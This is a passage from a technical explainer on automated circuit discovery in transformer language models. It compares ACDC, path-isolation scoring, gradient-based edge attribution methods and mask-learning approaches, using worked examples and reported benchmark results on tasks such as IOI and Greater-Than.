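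Conmy and colleagues completed their main IOI run in 8 minutes on one A100 graphics card, using 50 prompts from a single template and treating each head as one node. Larger experiments that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Two years later, *APP* (2025), which uses task-specific pruning to speed up path patching, still described circuit discovery as computationally intensive.

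### The 2023 evaluation

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five tasks by comparing its results with a known or previously published circuit for each. Three were language-model tasks: IOI, Greater-Than (the task with the years) and Docstring (completing argument names in code documentation). The other two were small programs compiled into transformers with Tracr. One calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are "x", and the other reverses a list.

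They compared ACDC with adapted versions of two earlier methods. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns a mask over the model's components. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components using gradients and keeps the highest-ranked ones. For each method, they varied the setting that controls circuit size, such as ACDC's threshold. They then plotted a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of the answer key's edges that the method found against the share of other edges that it wrongly included. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that separates the two kinds of edge perfectly and 0.5 for guessing.

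| Task | Quantity optimised | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| IOI | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | Task metric | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Tracr, proportion | Task metric | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
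| Tracr, reverse | Task metric | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC ranked first on all three language tasks. It still ranked first when Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges, a fairer test for SP and HISP because both select nodes. With each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI, ACDC ranked last on IOI and Greater-Than. Conmy and colleagues attributed this to over-optimisation, in which the search finds a subgraph that performs the task more strongly than the full model.

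These results all use counterfactual values for the removed edges. When the researchers used zeros instead, ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, but its area on IOI with KL divergence fell to 0.539, below HISP's 0.792. The paper's text also counts the list-reversing program among ACDC's wins, which is inconsistent with the 0.200 in its table. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the method "is not robust", and later researchers compared it with newer gradient methods on broader tests.

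The paper's best-known result is that ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small for Greater-Than, all of them in the hand-found circuit, and recovered all five types of component. But ACDC found only about 26% of that circuit's 262 edges, and the run used the task metric, for which the area under the curve was 0.461, slightly worse than guessing. The result shows what ACDC can do at one well-chosen threshold, but a researcher studying a new behaviour would have no known circuit to help choose that threshold.

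### Why a hand-found circuit is a weak answer key

Hand-found circuits can contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Conmy and colleagues ran each circuit by itself to see how well it reproduced the model's behavior. The Greater-Than circuit did fairly well, with a probability difference of 72% between correct and incorrect years, compared with 84% for the full model. The IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

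The hand-found Docstring circuit, which has 37 edges, had an average logit difference of −1.6, so it favoured wrong answers, while the full model scored 0.48. One of ACDC's circuits for the same task had 258 edges and scored 0.58. Its KL divergence from the full model was 0.33, compared with 1.1 for the hand-found circuit. Most of those 258 edges count as errors when the hand-found circuit is treated as the correct answer, so a method can score worse for finding a circuit that matches the model better.

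Conmy and colleagues constructed some of the answer key themselves. Wang and colleagues had described groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues converted the groups into edges by joining every head in one group to every head in the next. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLP blocks, whose role Wang and colleagues had not worked out. The resulting IOI circuit had 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues left out many early connections because including them would have more than doubled the circuit's size.

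*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post about the 2024 experiments by Miller and colleagues, makes the more basic objection that the type of ablation determines which task the circuit has to perform, and therefore which circuit is best. A reference circuit that researchers found with one type of ablation, such as the IOI circuit, which they found with mean ablation, may be the wrong standard for judging a method like ACDC that normally uses another.

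The Tracr circuits avoid most of these problems because their structure is known. However, they have only 10 and 15 edges, and whether ACDC recovered them depended on the choice of ablation.

### Scoring whole paths

Removing an edge in ACDC changes everything that travels along it. In the five-edge example, the edge from the input to A feeds two paths, one straight from A to the output and one through B, so a single score for the edge cannot show which path matters.

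Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score complete paths from the input embedding to the logits, a method they call Isolating Path Effects. For a path a → b → c → output, they calculate how a change at the start travels along that path alone:

Δa = fa(x′a) − fa(xa)
Δb = fb(xb + Δa) − fb(xb)
Δc = fc(xc + Δb) − fc(xc)

Here fa is the function that node a computes, xa is its input on the original prompt, and x′a is its input on the counterfactual. To delete the path's contribution instead of replacing it, they set Δa to −fa(xa). Each later node on the path receives its usual input plus the change from the node before it. They add Δc to the final residual stream, recalculate the logits and measure the difference. Only the nodes on the path have to run again, so each score takes little compute.

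Patching the single edge b → c would give a different result. The change would include everything b had received, from a or elsewhere, and c would pass its altered output to every later node. Isolating Path Effects prevents c's change from reaching any later node except the output.

The newer contribution of Brunello and colleagues is an automatic search for paths, since earlier methods could already isolate a single path. With the copied graph of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a researcher can change one path by itself, and in the two-layer example above the two methods' calculations are identical. *Observable Propagation* (2023) also describes how to score a single path through several components. Brunello and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say that earlier path patching removes sets of paths that share edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025),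 the organisers' report on the competition they entered, repeats the claim.

A transformer has too many paths to score them all, so the search starts at the logits and extends paths backwards one node at a time. It drops any partial path whose score is below a threshold and stops extending a path once it reaches the embedding. This assumes that a full path contributes no more than the partial path it extends, which may not hold. If two paths with opposite effects enter the same head, they could cancel out, and the search would discard both. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports that cancellation between pathways is common in the networks it covers.

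On IOI, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. They excluded the negative name movers from this comparison, and the hand-found circuit has the weaknesses already described. Lowering the threshold recovers more of the circuit, but the number of paths to evaluate grows exponentially. They consider the current version of their method unsuitable for much larger models. On the MIB benchmark, the method did much better on GPT-2 small than on Qwen2.5, which has more layers.

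MIB also requires a score for each edge, so they scored each edge by summing the scores of the paths that contain it. This discards the information about which edges work together. Chen, Yang and colleagues object that single-edge ablation loses the same kind of information. They propose extracting "skill paths" from a circuit that another method has already found. Each skill path is a linear chain of components that isolates one skill.

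## Estimating the importance of connections from gradients

ACDC and path patching run the model again for every connection they test. Gradient methods avoid those extra runs by estimating each connection's effect. The estimates are sometimes badly wrong, and researchers have proposed many ways to improve them.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, adapted Nanda's attribution patching to edges, creating EAP.

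Take an edge from node u to node v. The input to v, written h, is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. Patching the edge replaces one term of that sum, u's output on the original prompt (zu), with u's output on the counterfactual prompt (z′u). The input to v therefore changes by δ = z′u − zu. A Taylor expansion gives the metric after the change:

m(h + δ) = m(h) + δ · ∇m(h) + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient ∇m(h) lists how steeply the metric rises with each entry of h. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives, which describe how those slopes themselves change. EAP keeps the term with the gradient and drops everything after it, so the estimated indirect effect is

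IE(u → v) ≈ (z′u − zu) · ∇m(h)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If patching changes u's output by (−0.5, 0.2) and the gradient at v is (3, 1), the estimated effect is −1.5 + 0.2 = −1.3.

EAP gets everything it needs from three passes for each pair of prompts.

1. A forward pass on the counterfactual prompt gives z′u for every node.
2. A forward pass on the original prompt gives zu for every node, along with the metric.
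3. A backward pass from that metric gives the gradient at every node's input. This is the same procedure that computes gradients during training.

One backward pass is enough because the edges into v are added together, so the metric has the same gradient with respect to each of them. The roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small end at 445 inputs: three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLP blocks and one for the logits. After the three passes, each edge's score is a single dot product.

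Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute values. This can select edges that don't connect to the rest of the circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead start at the logits and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that feeds a node already in the circuit. They found that this gave more faithful circuits.

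EAP needs a task metric such as the logit difference. It cannot use KL divergence, although ACDC worked best with that metric, because the gradient would be zero. On the original prompt, the unpatched model matches itself exactly, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero.

### Poor estimates, good rankings

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, with the hand-found circuits as the answer key. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the other. They concluded that EAP outperformed all earlier methods, partly because it was so much cheaper. (They describe ACDC's cost as growing exponentially with the number of nodes, but the growth is roughly quadratic.)

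But the estimates were inaccurate. In the Docstring model, which is small enough to patch every edge, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). Syed and colleagues inferred from the slope of the best-fitting line that EAP overstated effects by about a factor of two. The outliers they examined involved edges from the embeddings.

A ranking can still be useful despite errors like these, because it only has to place important edges above unimportant ones. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The signs were also sensible, mostly negative for edges from the name movers and mostly positive for edges from the negative name movers. Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest. This combination outperformed EAP alone on the Docstring task.

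### When the gradient is flat

Suppose a component with activation z affects the output through min(z, 1), which rises with z until z reaches 1 and then stays level. The activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. But the function is flat at z = 2, so the gradient is 0 and so is EAP's estimate, a problem called saturation.

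Averaging the gradient over the whole range gives a better answer.

| Value of z | Gradient of min(z, 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0 |
| 1.75 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 |

Since z moves a distance of 2, the estimate has size 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

The estimate can also be too large on the same curve. If the patch raises z from 0 to 2, the gradient at the starting point is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the true effect. Syed and colleagues found curves that bent this way when they gradually changed the activations on their outlying edges.

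### Averaging gradients with EAP-IG

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to measure the influence of a network's inputs, averages slopes along a path in this way. Hanna and colleagues combined the technique with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. They mix the token embeddings of the two prompts in Z different proportions and run the model forwards and backwards on each mixture. With e for the original embeddings and e′ for the counterfactual ones, the score is

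score(u → v) = (z′u − zu) · (1/Z) × Σ ∇m(h), with the embeddings set to e′ + (k/Z)(e − e′)

where the sum runs over k = 1 to Z. The cost is of order Z passes, however many layers the model has. Hanna and colleagues used Z = 5 and found that 3 would probably have been enough. Their formula samples the end of each interval instead of the middle, so five steps in the example above would fall at z = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The estimate would then be 0.8.

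Mixing embeddings doesn't guarantee that an activation deep in the model moves steadily from one value to the other. The 2024 method of Marks and colleagues mixes the node's own output instead:

score(u → v) = (z′u − zu) · (1/Z) × Σ ∇m(h), with u's output set to z′u + (k/Z)(zu − z′u)

Changing an early node also changes the nodes after it, so this version has to process the layers separately. With Z steps and L layers, it needs on the order of Z × L passes. For GPT-2 small with five steps, that is about 60 passes instead of 5. Hanna and colleagues compared the two versions on six tasks and found that they worked about equally well.

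They also tried averaging only two gradients, one from each prompt. EAP-IG beat this simpler method on just one of the six tasks. In the saturation example, two gradients happen to give the exact answer because the curve bends halfway along the path.

The name EAP-IG can refer to different calculations. Seth and colleagues describe their toolkit with a formula that mixes the input to the receiving node. AutoCircuit, a library by Miller and colleagues, mixes the outputs of all the nodes at once. Hanna and colleagues found that approach less faithful than their own version on every task except IOI.

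#### What the averaging improved

Hanna and colleagues measured the faithfulness of circuits in GPT-2 small on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model on counterfactual prompts. EAP-IG with the task metric equalled or beat EAP on all six tasks. The difference was largest on naming a word's category and on subject–verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, and at 100 and 200 edges, removing disconnected nodes left no circuit. EAP had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and the other edges were of little use without it.

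The results on IOI were less encouraging. With the logit difference as the metric, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

Closer estimates of the exact effects only partly explain EAP-IG's advantage over EAP. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from exact patching, and this was always higher than EAP's. However, its errors were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately than EAP did. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 edges. The order of the rest hardly mattered because Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges.

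Matching exact patching scores is also an imperfect goal for gradient methods, because exact patching still tests each edge alone. On the task of naming a word's category, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have achieved this by leaving out heads that lower the model's performance. EAP-IG circuits can also change with the sample of prompts, which affects how far a single circuit can be relied on.

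### Correcting for curvature

EAP-IG handles a curved response by sampling it at several points. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead calculate the second-order term that attribution patching drops, ½ δᵀHδ. For example, if the output is z² and z falls from 3 to 1, the slope at 3 gives an estimated change of −12. Adding the second-order term, which is 4, gives the exact change of −8.

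Their main finding is that most of the curvature causing the error comes from the network's response downstream, rather than from the patched component itself, such as a neuron's activation function. The two curvatures differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had almost no correlation. Correcting with the component's own curvature, an obvious remedy, produced errors of more than 750%.

Zhang and Wang tested their correction mainly on attention heads, scored one at a time. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

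| Model, on IOI | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Too expensive |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where patching changes the activations so much that the expansion becomes inaccurate. It would also fail on the saturation example, since min(z, 1) has no curvature at z = 2. Splitting the change into smaller steps helps in both cases.

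The correction loses much of attribution patching's speed because it requires at least one additional backward pass for each head on each prompt, so compute again grows with the number of components. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the heads whose second-order term is large compared with the original estimate. On IOI in GPT-2, this kept 97% of the full correction's improvement with 28% of its compute.

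Head 4.11 ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves it up to 12th. Without the correction, a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, although the original IOI study classified it as a previous-token head.

### Changing how gradients flow backwards

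Two other methods keep the single backward pass but change its rules.

#### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the ordinary gradient with one from a simplified model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules it uses for Llama models. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats three quantities as constants: the scaling factor in layer normalisation, the gate in the activation function, and the attention weights. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations together.

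The saturation example shows why holding a factor constant can help. At z = 2 the output is 1, which equals 0.5 × 2. Treating the 0.5 as a constant slope gives an estimate of −2 × 0.5 = −1, which is exact only because the counterfactual value is 0.

RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. RelP gave better circuits in almost all of their comparisons on subject–verb agreement. The original paper, *RelP* (2025), compared RelP's scores with exact patching over 100 IOI prompts in eight models. RelP matched exact patching more closely than ordinary attribution patching did, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

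Treating attention weights as constants, however, ignores any effect a component has by changing where later heads attend. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries, so their most important connections would score zero under the rules that Arora and colleagues describe.

#### Interaction-aware backpropagation

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which keeps the gradient through the attention weights but changes how it is calculated. GIM addresses a form of self-repair inside a single attention head.

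Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Lowering the attention score of either of the first two positions alone shifts weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Only lowering both would change the output. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, even though the two positions together determine the result.

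For a score a at position j, the gradient is

∂m/∂aj = sj × Σ sk (gj − gk)

where the sum runs over the other positions k. The s terms are the attention weights, and g is the metric's slope with respect to each weight. When the positions that receive attention have the same slope, the differences cancel. GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, for example to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the slopes are 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first position becomes 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08, so the position receives some credit.

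GIM also holds the layer-normalisation factor constant. Removing a component usually makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains and hides part of the removal's effect.

The method's other change is to halve gradients at multiplications, as RelP does. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with an input of 3 that the model multiplies by 4 to get a query and by 5 to get a key. The product of the query and key is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to 0 reduces the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the input's effect twice, once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct drop of 180. With a counterfactual input of 1, however, the true drop is 160 and the halved estimate is 120, so the rule can underestimate an effect.

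Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieved the best results to date on MIB's circuit track. Zhang and Wang found that GIM was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. These results are compatible because GIM is designed to estimate what happens when several interacting components change together. It therefore gives a larger score to a component with a good backup, even though that component has a small effect by itself.

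### Other paths, token positions and decompositions

EAP-GP, another response to saturation, changes the path along which EAP-IG averages its gradients. EAP-IG uses a straight path, which can spend many of its steps in a flat region. According to Seth and colleagues, EAP-GP starts at the original embeddings and chooses each step by following the gradient that brings the model's output closest to its output on the counterfactual. It needs about twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps.

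The usual graph has one node for each head across the whole prompt, so an edge's score is a sum over token positions. An edge with an effect of +0.6 at one position and −0.6 at another scores zero, and a threshold will remove it. Position-aware discovery avoids this cancellation by scoring each position separately. The separate scores also show where in the sentence the edge matters, as the hand-found IOI circuit does. However, this multiplies the number of scores, and positions are hard to match across prompts of different lengths. CircuitKIT includes a position-aware version of EAP, but Seth and colleagues have validated it only on IOI in GPT-2.

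Contextual decomposition uses no gradients. It splits each activation into one part that comes from a chosen source and another that comes from everything else, then carries both parts forward through the model. The source's importance is the amount of its signal that reaches the prediction. The method needs only the original prompts, which helps when a suitable counterfactual is hard to construct.

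Adding activations or multiplying them by fixed weights keeps the source's part separate from the rest, but multiplying two activations together mixes the parts. Suppose the activations are 3 + 2 and 4 + 1, with the source's part first in each. Their product is 25, of which 12 (3 × 4) comes only from the source and 2 (2 × 1) only from the rest. The remaining 11 comes from both, so the method needs a rule for dividing it. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for MLP blocks with such products is an approximation.

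### Using similarity instead of intervention

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes method (2024) also avoids gradients and counterfactuals. It compares each vector arriving at a node with the sum of all the vectors arriving there. A connection counts as important if its vector closely resembles the sum. Starting from the prediction, the method follows the important connections backwards to build a graph.

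The comparison measures how much a component contributes to the model's internal state, which may differ from how much it contributes to the answer. In IOI, a head could supply a large part of the vector at the final position without affecting the choice between "Mary" and "John", while another head's small contribution could decide it.

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, score each component by how much its output changes between the original and counterfactual prompts, measured along a direction that separates the two candidate answers. They find this direction by running each answer through the model by itself and taking the difference between the resulting vectors in the last layer. To find edges, they work backwards and divide each component's score among the earlier components that feed it.

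They report results comparable to gradient-based methods across four model families. To keep the procedure simple, they consider only the final token position and ignore layer normalisation. The method makes a small causal intervention inside attention heads, although they describe it as free of causal intervention. To divide credit between a head's query, key and value, they recalculate the head with all eight combinations of original and counterfactual inputs, but they do not run the rest of the model to see the effect.

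### Comparing gradients across paraphrases

Most of the gradient methods above depend on a pair of prompts, an original and a counterfactual, and changing the counterfactual can change the resulting circuit. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pair with several paraphrases of the same prompt. Its method, spectral circuit analysis, assumes that the gradients of paraphrases share a component related to the task and differ in components related to the wording.

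These are gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. The researchers average them over the paraphrases of each example, which reduces the influence of any one wording. They then treat the attention heads in each layer as one block, and the MLP matrices in each layer as another. For each block, singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of the gradients across examples. The researchers keep the fewest directions that account for 95% of their total squared size. A unit's score is

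score(unit) = consistency of its block × unit's share of the block's main directions

To measure consistency, they scale each example's gradient to length 1 and find the length of the average. The result is 1 if every gradient points the same way, about 0.71 for two gradients at right angles, and 0 for two opposite gradients. They adjust the unit's share for its number of weights, so that a large matrix does not score highly just because of its size.

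Zhang and colleagues report that the method matched or outperformed EAP and related methods on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the hand-found circuit (a precision of 1.0). That circuit has 26 heads, and this result does not show that the method would find the other 16.

The method ranks heads and MLP matrices, not the connections between them. It still needs a contrast if the metric compares a correct answer with a wrong one, as the logit difference does. The researchers also use counterfactual activations to evaluate the circuits. Paraphrasing does not solve saturation either. If a component is on a flat part of its curve for every version of the prompt, its average gradient will still give a score near zero.

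## Learning which components to keep, and scoring them in sets

Mask learning adjusts the whole circuit at once, whereas ACDC and the gradient methods evaluate connections separately or one after another and then build a circuit from the results. Researchers attach a number between 0 and 1 to every edge or node, run the model with all of these numbers applied, and use gradient descent to push most of them towards 0 while preserving the behaviour being studied.

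### Training a mask over edges

Subnetwork Probing, one of the methods Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC in 2023, learns a mask over nodes. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, moved the mask to the edges. Each edge from a node u to a later node v has its own mask value g, and v receives

input to v = Σ [ g × zu + (1 − g) × z′u ]

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes, and zu and z′u are u's original and counterfactual outputs, as in EAP. At g = 1 the edge is intact, and at g = 0 it carries only the counterfactual value, as a removed edge does in ACDC.

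Training uses values between 0 and 1 because gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and an on/off switch has none. GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges allow about 2^32,000 circuits, too many to test individually. But if training ends with an edge at 0.5, the next node has come to depend on a mixture of two prompts, and rounding the value to 0 or 1 can change the model's answer.

Bhaskar and colleagues reduce this problem with the hard concrete distribution, which comes from research on shrinking networks. They train a number w for each edge. At every training step they draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and compute

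q = σ((2/3) × ln(r / (1 − r)) + w)
g = min(1, max(0, 1.2q − 0.1))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second line stretches that range slightly past both ends and then clips it, so some draws land exactly on 0 or 1. At w = 0 about 3% of draws are exactly 1 and another 3% exactly 0. At w = 3 about 71% are exactly 1. As training pushes w up or down, the model runs more and more often with the edge fully on or fully off.

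The loss adds the behaviour lost to a penalty on size. In its simplest form,

loss = KL(full model ‖ circuit) + λ × number of edges kept

Suppose one circuit has 400 edges and a divergence of 0.30, and another has 900 edges and a divergence of 0.25 (both invented). With λ = 0.0002 the losses are 0.38 and 0.43, so the smaller circuit wins. With λ = 0.00005 they are 0.32 and 0.295, and the larger one wins. Edge Pruning replaces the fixed λ with a target:

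loss = KL(full model ‖ circuit) + λ1(t − s) + λ2(t − s)²

Here s is the share of edges removed so far, and t is the target share, which rises from 0 over most of the run. While s lags behind t, training increases λ1 and λ2, which raises the pressure to remove edges until s catches up. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained only edge masks, the runs stalled with too many edges left. So they added a mask value for each node, which multiplies the values of all its outgoing edges, so that training could switch off many edges at once.

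#### What it costs, and a 13-billion-parameter model

A typical Edge Pruning run on GPT-2 small takes about 45 minutes for 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each. The number of steps is fixed, so dataset size hardly affects the running time. On one H100 graphics card, Edge Pruning took 2,756 seconds with 200 IOI examples and 3,042 seconds with 100,000. For the same dataset sizes, EAP's time rose from 21 seconds to 12,260. ACDC needed more than five hours for 200 examples. Edge Pruning uses more memory than training a mask over nodes, because each node receives its own mix of earlier outputs, so the model has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping one running sum.

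Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges in their graph. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt contained only an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained three solved examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges was right 87.25% of the time, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

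The two circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 90% and 91.25% of prompts, in a task with only two possible answers, so similar accuracy does not mean identical behaviour. A thousand edges are also hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues managed to describe one fragment, in which a head attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and a later head uses the result at the value that follows. They suspect that the model guesses the value of a nested expression and checks it later, but they did not test this.

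### Constants and noise in place of counterfactuals

Unlike Edge Pruning, optimal ablation doesn't need a counterfactual for every prompt, because it replaces components' values with learned constants. Li and Janson, who proposed it in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement deletes information, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a model relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component, it should give each answer a probability of 50%. If a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the damage looks much worse.

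On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block did 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Optimal ablation necessarily does less damage, because its constant is trained to minimize it, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the damage from zero ablation comes from the zeros themselves.

The best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. ACDC and EAP therefore cannot search for a circuit under optimal ablation, because a researcher would have to retrain the constants for every candidate circuit. A mask learner can train the mask and the constants together, as Li and Janson's Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) does. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues instead train the constants in advance for up to 1,000 steps, starting from each component's mean. Any discovery method can then use these constants, but each one fits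 a model missing only that component.

UGS trains a value θ for each edge, the estimated probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. An edge with θ = 0.9 is fully on in 85.5% of draws, fully off in 5.5%, and partly on in the other 9%. To update θ, UGS averages the slope of the loss over the draws where the edge is partly on, then adds the slope of the size penalty. The average slope between 0 and 1 estimates how much the loss changes when the edge goes from off to on, much as in integrated gradients. Most of the other edges are fully on or off, in a different combination for each prompt, so the estimate covers the edge's effect in many partial circuits. On IOI with counterfactual ablation, UGS found a 385-edge circuit, less than half the size of the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence.

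Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace activations with random noise. A component with activation h passes on

g × h + (1 − g) × noise

where the noise has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as h across the batch of prompts. The loss combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty on the information that gets through. For one component, the penalty is

−ln(1 − g) + ((1 − g)² − 1)/2 + g²(h − μ)² / (2σ²)

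It is 0 when g = 0. For an activation one standard deviation from the mean, it is about 0.44 at g = 0.5 and 2.21 at g = 0.9, so keeping a component nearly intact is expensive. (Bian and colleagues then merge the terms for all components into a formula that, as printed, takes the logarithm of a negative number. Presumably their code does something else.)

The method is attractive because nobody has to design counterfactual prompts for training. Bian and colleagues still use them for evaluation, so they train circuits under one kind of ablation and evaluate them under another. They ran the method on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). On the Greater-Than task, it did worse than ACDC when the circuit had few heads. They suggest this may be because many different years count as correct.

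### One ranking for every circuit size

Size penalties are awkward to tune. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, say that mask learning needs a lot of manual tuning and that training can be unstable. Bhaskar and colleagues had similar trouble setting the penalty's learning rate, even for the tiny model that reverses a list. They solved it by training for 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for their other small program. A conventional mask also targets only one circuit size, so comparing ten sizes means training at least ten masks.

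Matryoshka Attribution has no size penalty. It trains one score per component and sets the size of the circuit directly at each step.

1. Draw a budget k at random, from 1 up to one less than the number of components.
2. Add the same constant to every score and apply the logistic function, choosing the constant so that the resulting mask values sum to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output blended with its counterfactual value, in the proportion given by the mask.
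4. Adjust the scores to improve the result, which on MIB means raising the logit difference.

With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, step 2 gives these values:

| Score | Mask value at k = 1 | Mask value at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The order of the components is the same at every budget, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. After training, a circuit of size k is the top k components. Arora and colleagues estimate that finding circuits of the same sizes with older masks takes about 50 times as much compute.

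They also prove that after a single step of plain gradient descent, the scores match on average those of integrated gradients, with the points along the path weighted by how often each budget comes up. Further training lets the scores respond to circuits with many components missing, which a single pass of integrated gradients cannot do.

The budgets are drawn uniformly, so only about 1% of training steps involve circuits with fewer than 1% of the components. Most researchers look for circuits that small, and Bhaskar and colleagues' CodeLlama circuits had less than 0.04% of the edges. The method may still rank the top components well, despite training so little on small circuits. The logit difference also has no upper limit, so training can favour circuits that produce a larger difference than the full model does.

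| Method | What it trains | What replaces a missing part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | A value for each edge and each node | Counterfactual value | About 45 minutes per circuit on GPT-2 small; 35 hours on 32 H100s for CodeLlama-13B |
| UGS | A probability for each edge | Counterfactual, resampled, mean or optimal value | With optimal ablation, an extra constant to train for each node |
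| IBCircuit | A weight for each head or edge | Gaussian noise | 1,300 passes through the data for heads, 3,000 for edges |
| Matryoshka Attribution | A score for each component | Counterfactual value | About one-fiftieth of training older masks at many sizes |

### Why scores for single components mislead

Mask learning has another advantage over methods that score components separately, because it always evaluates a whole set. For example, suppose two heads contribute a = 1 and b = 1, the model's output is max(a, b), and removing a head sets its contribution to 0. Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

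| Output | Effect of removing a | Effect of removing b | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

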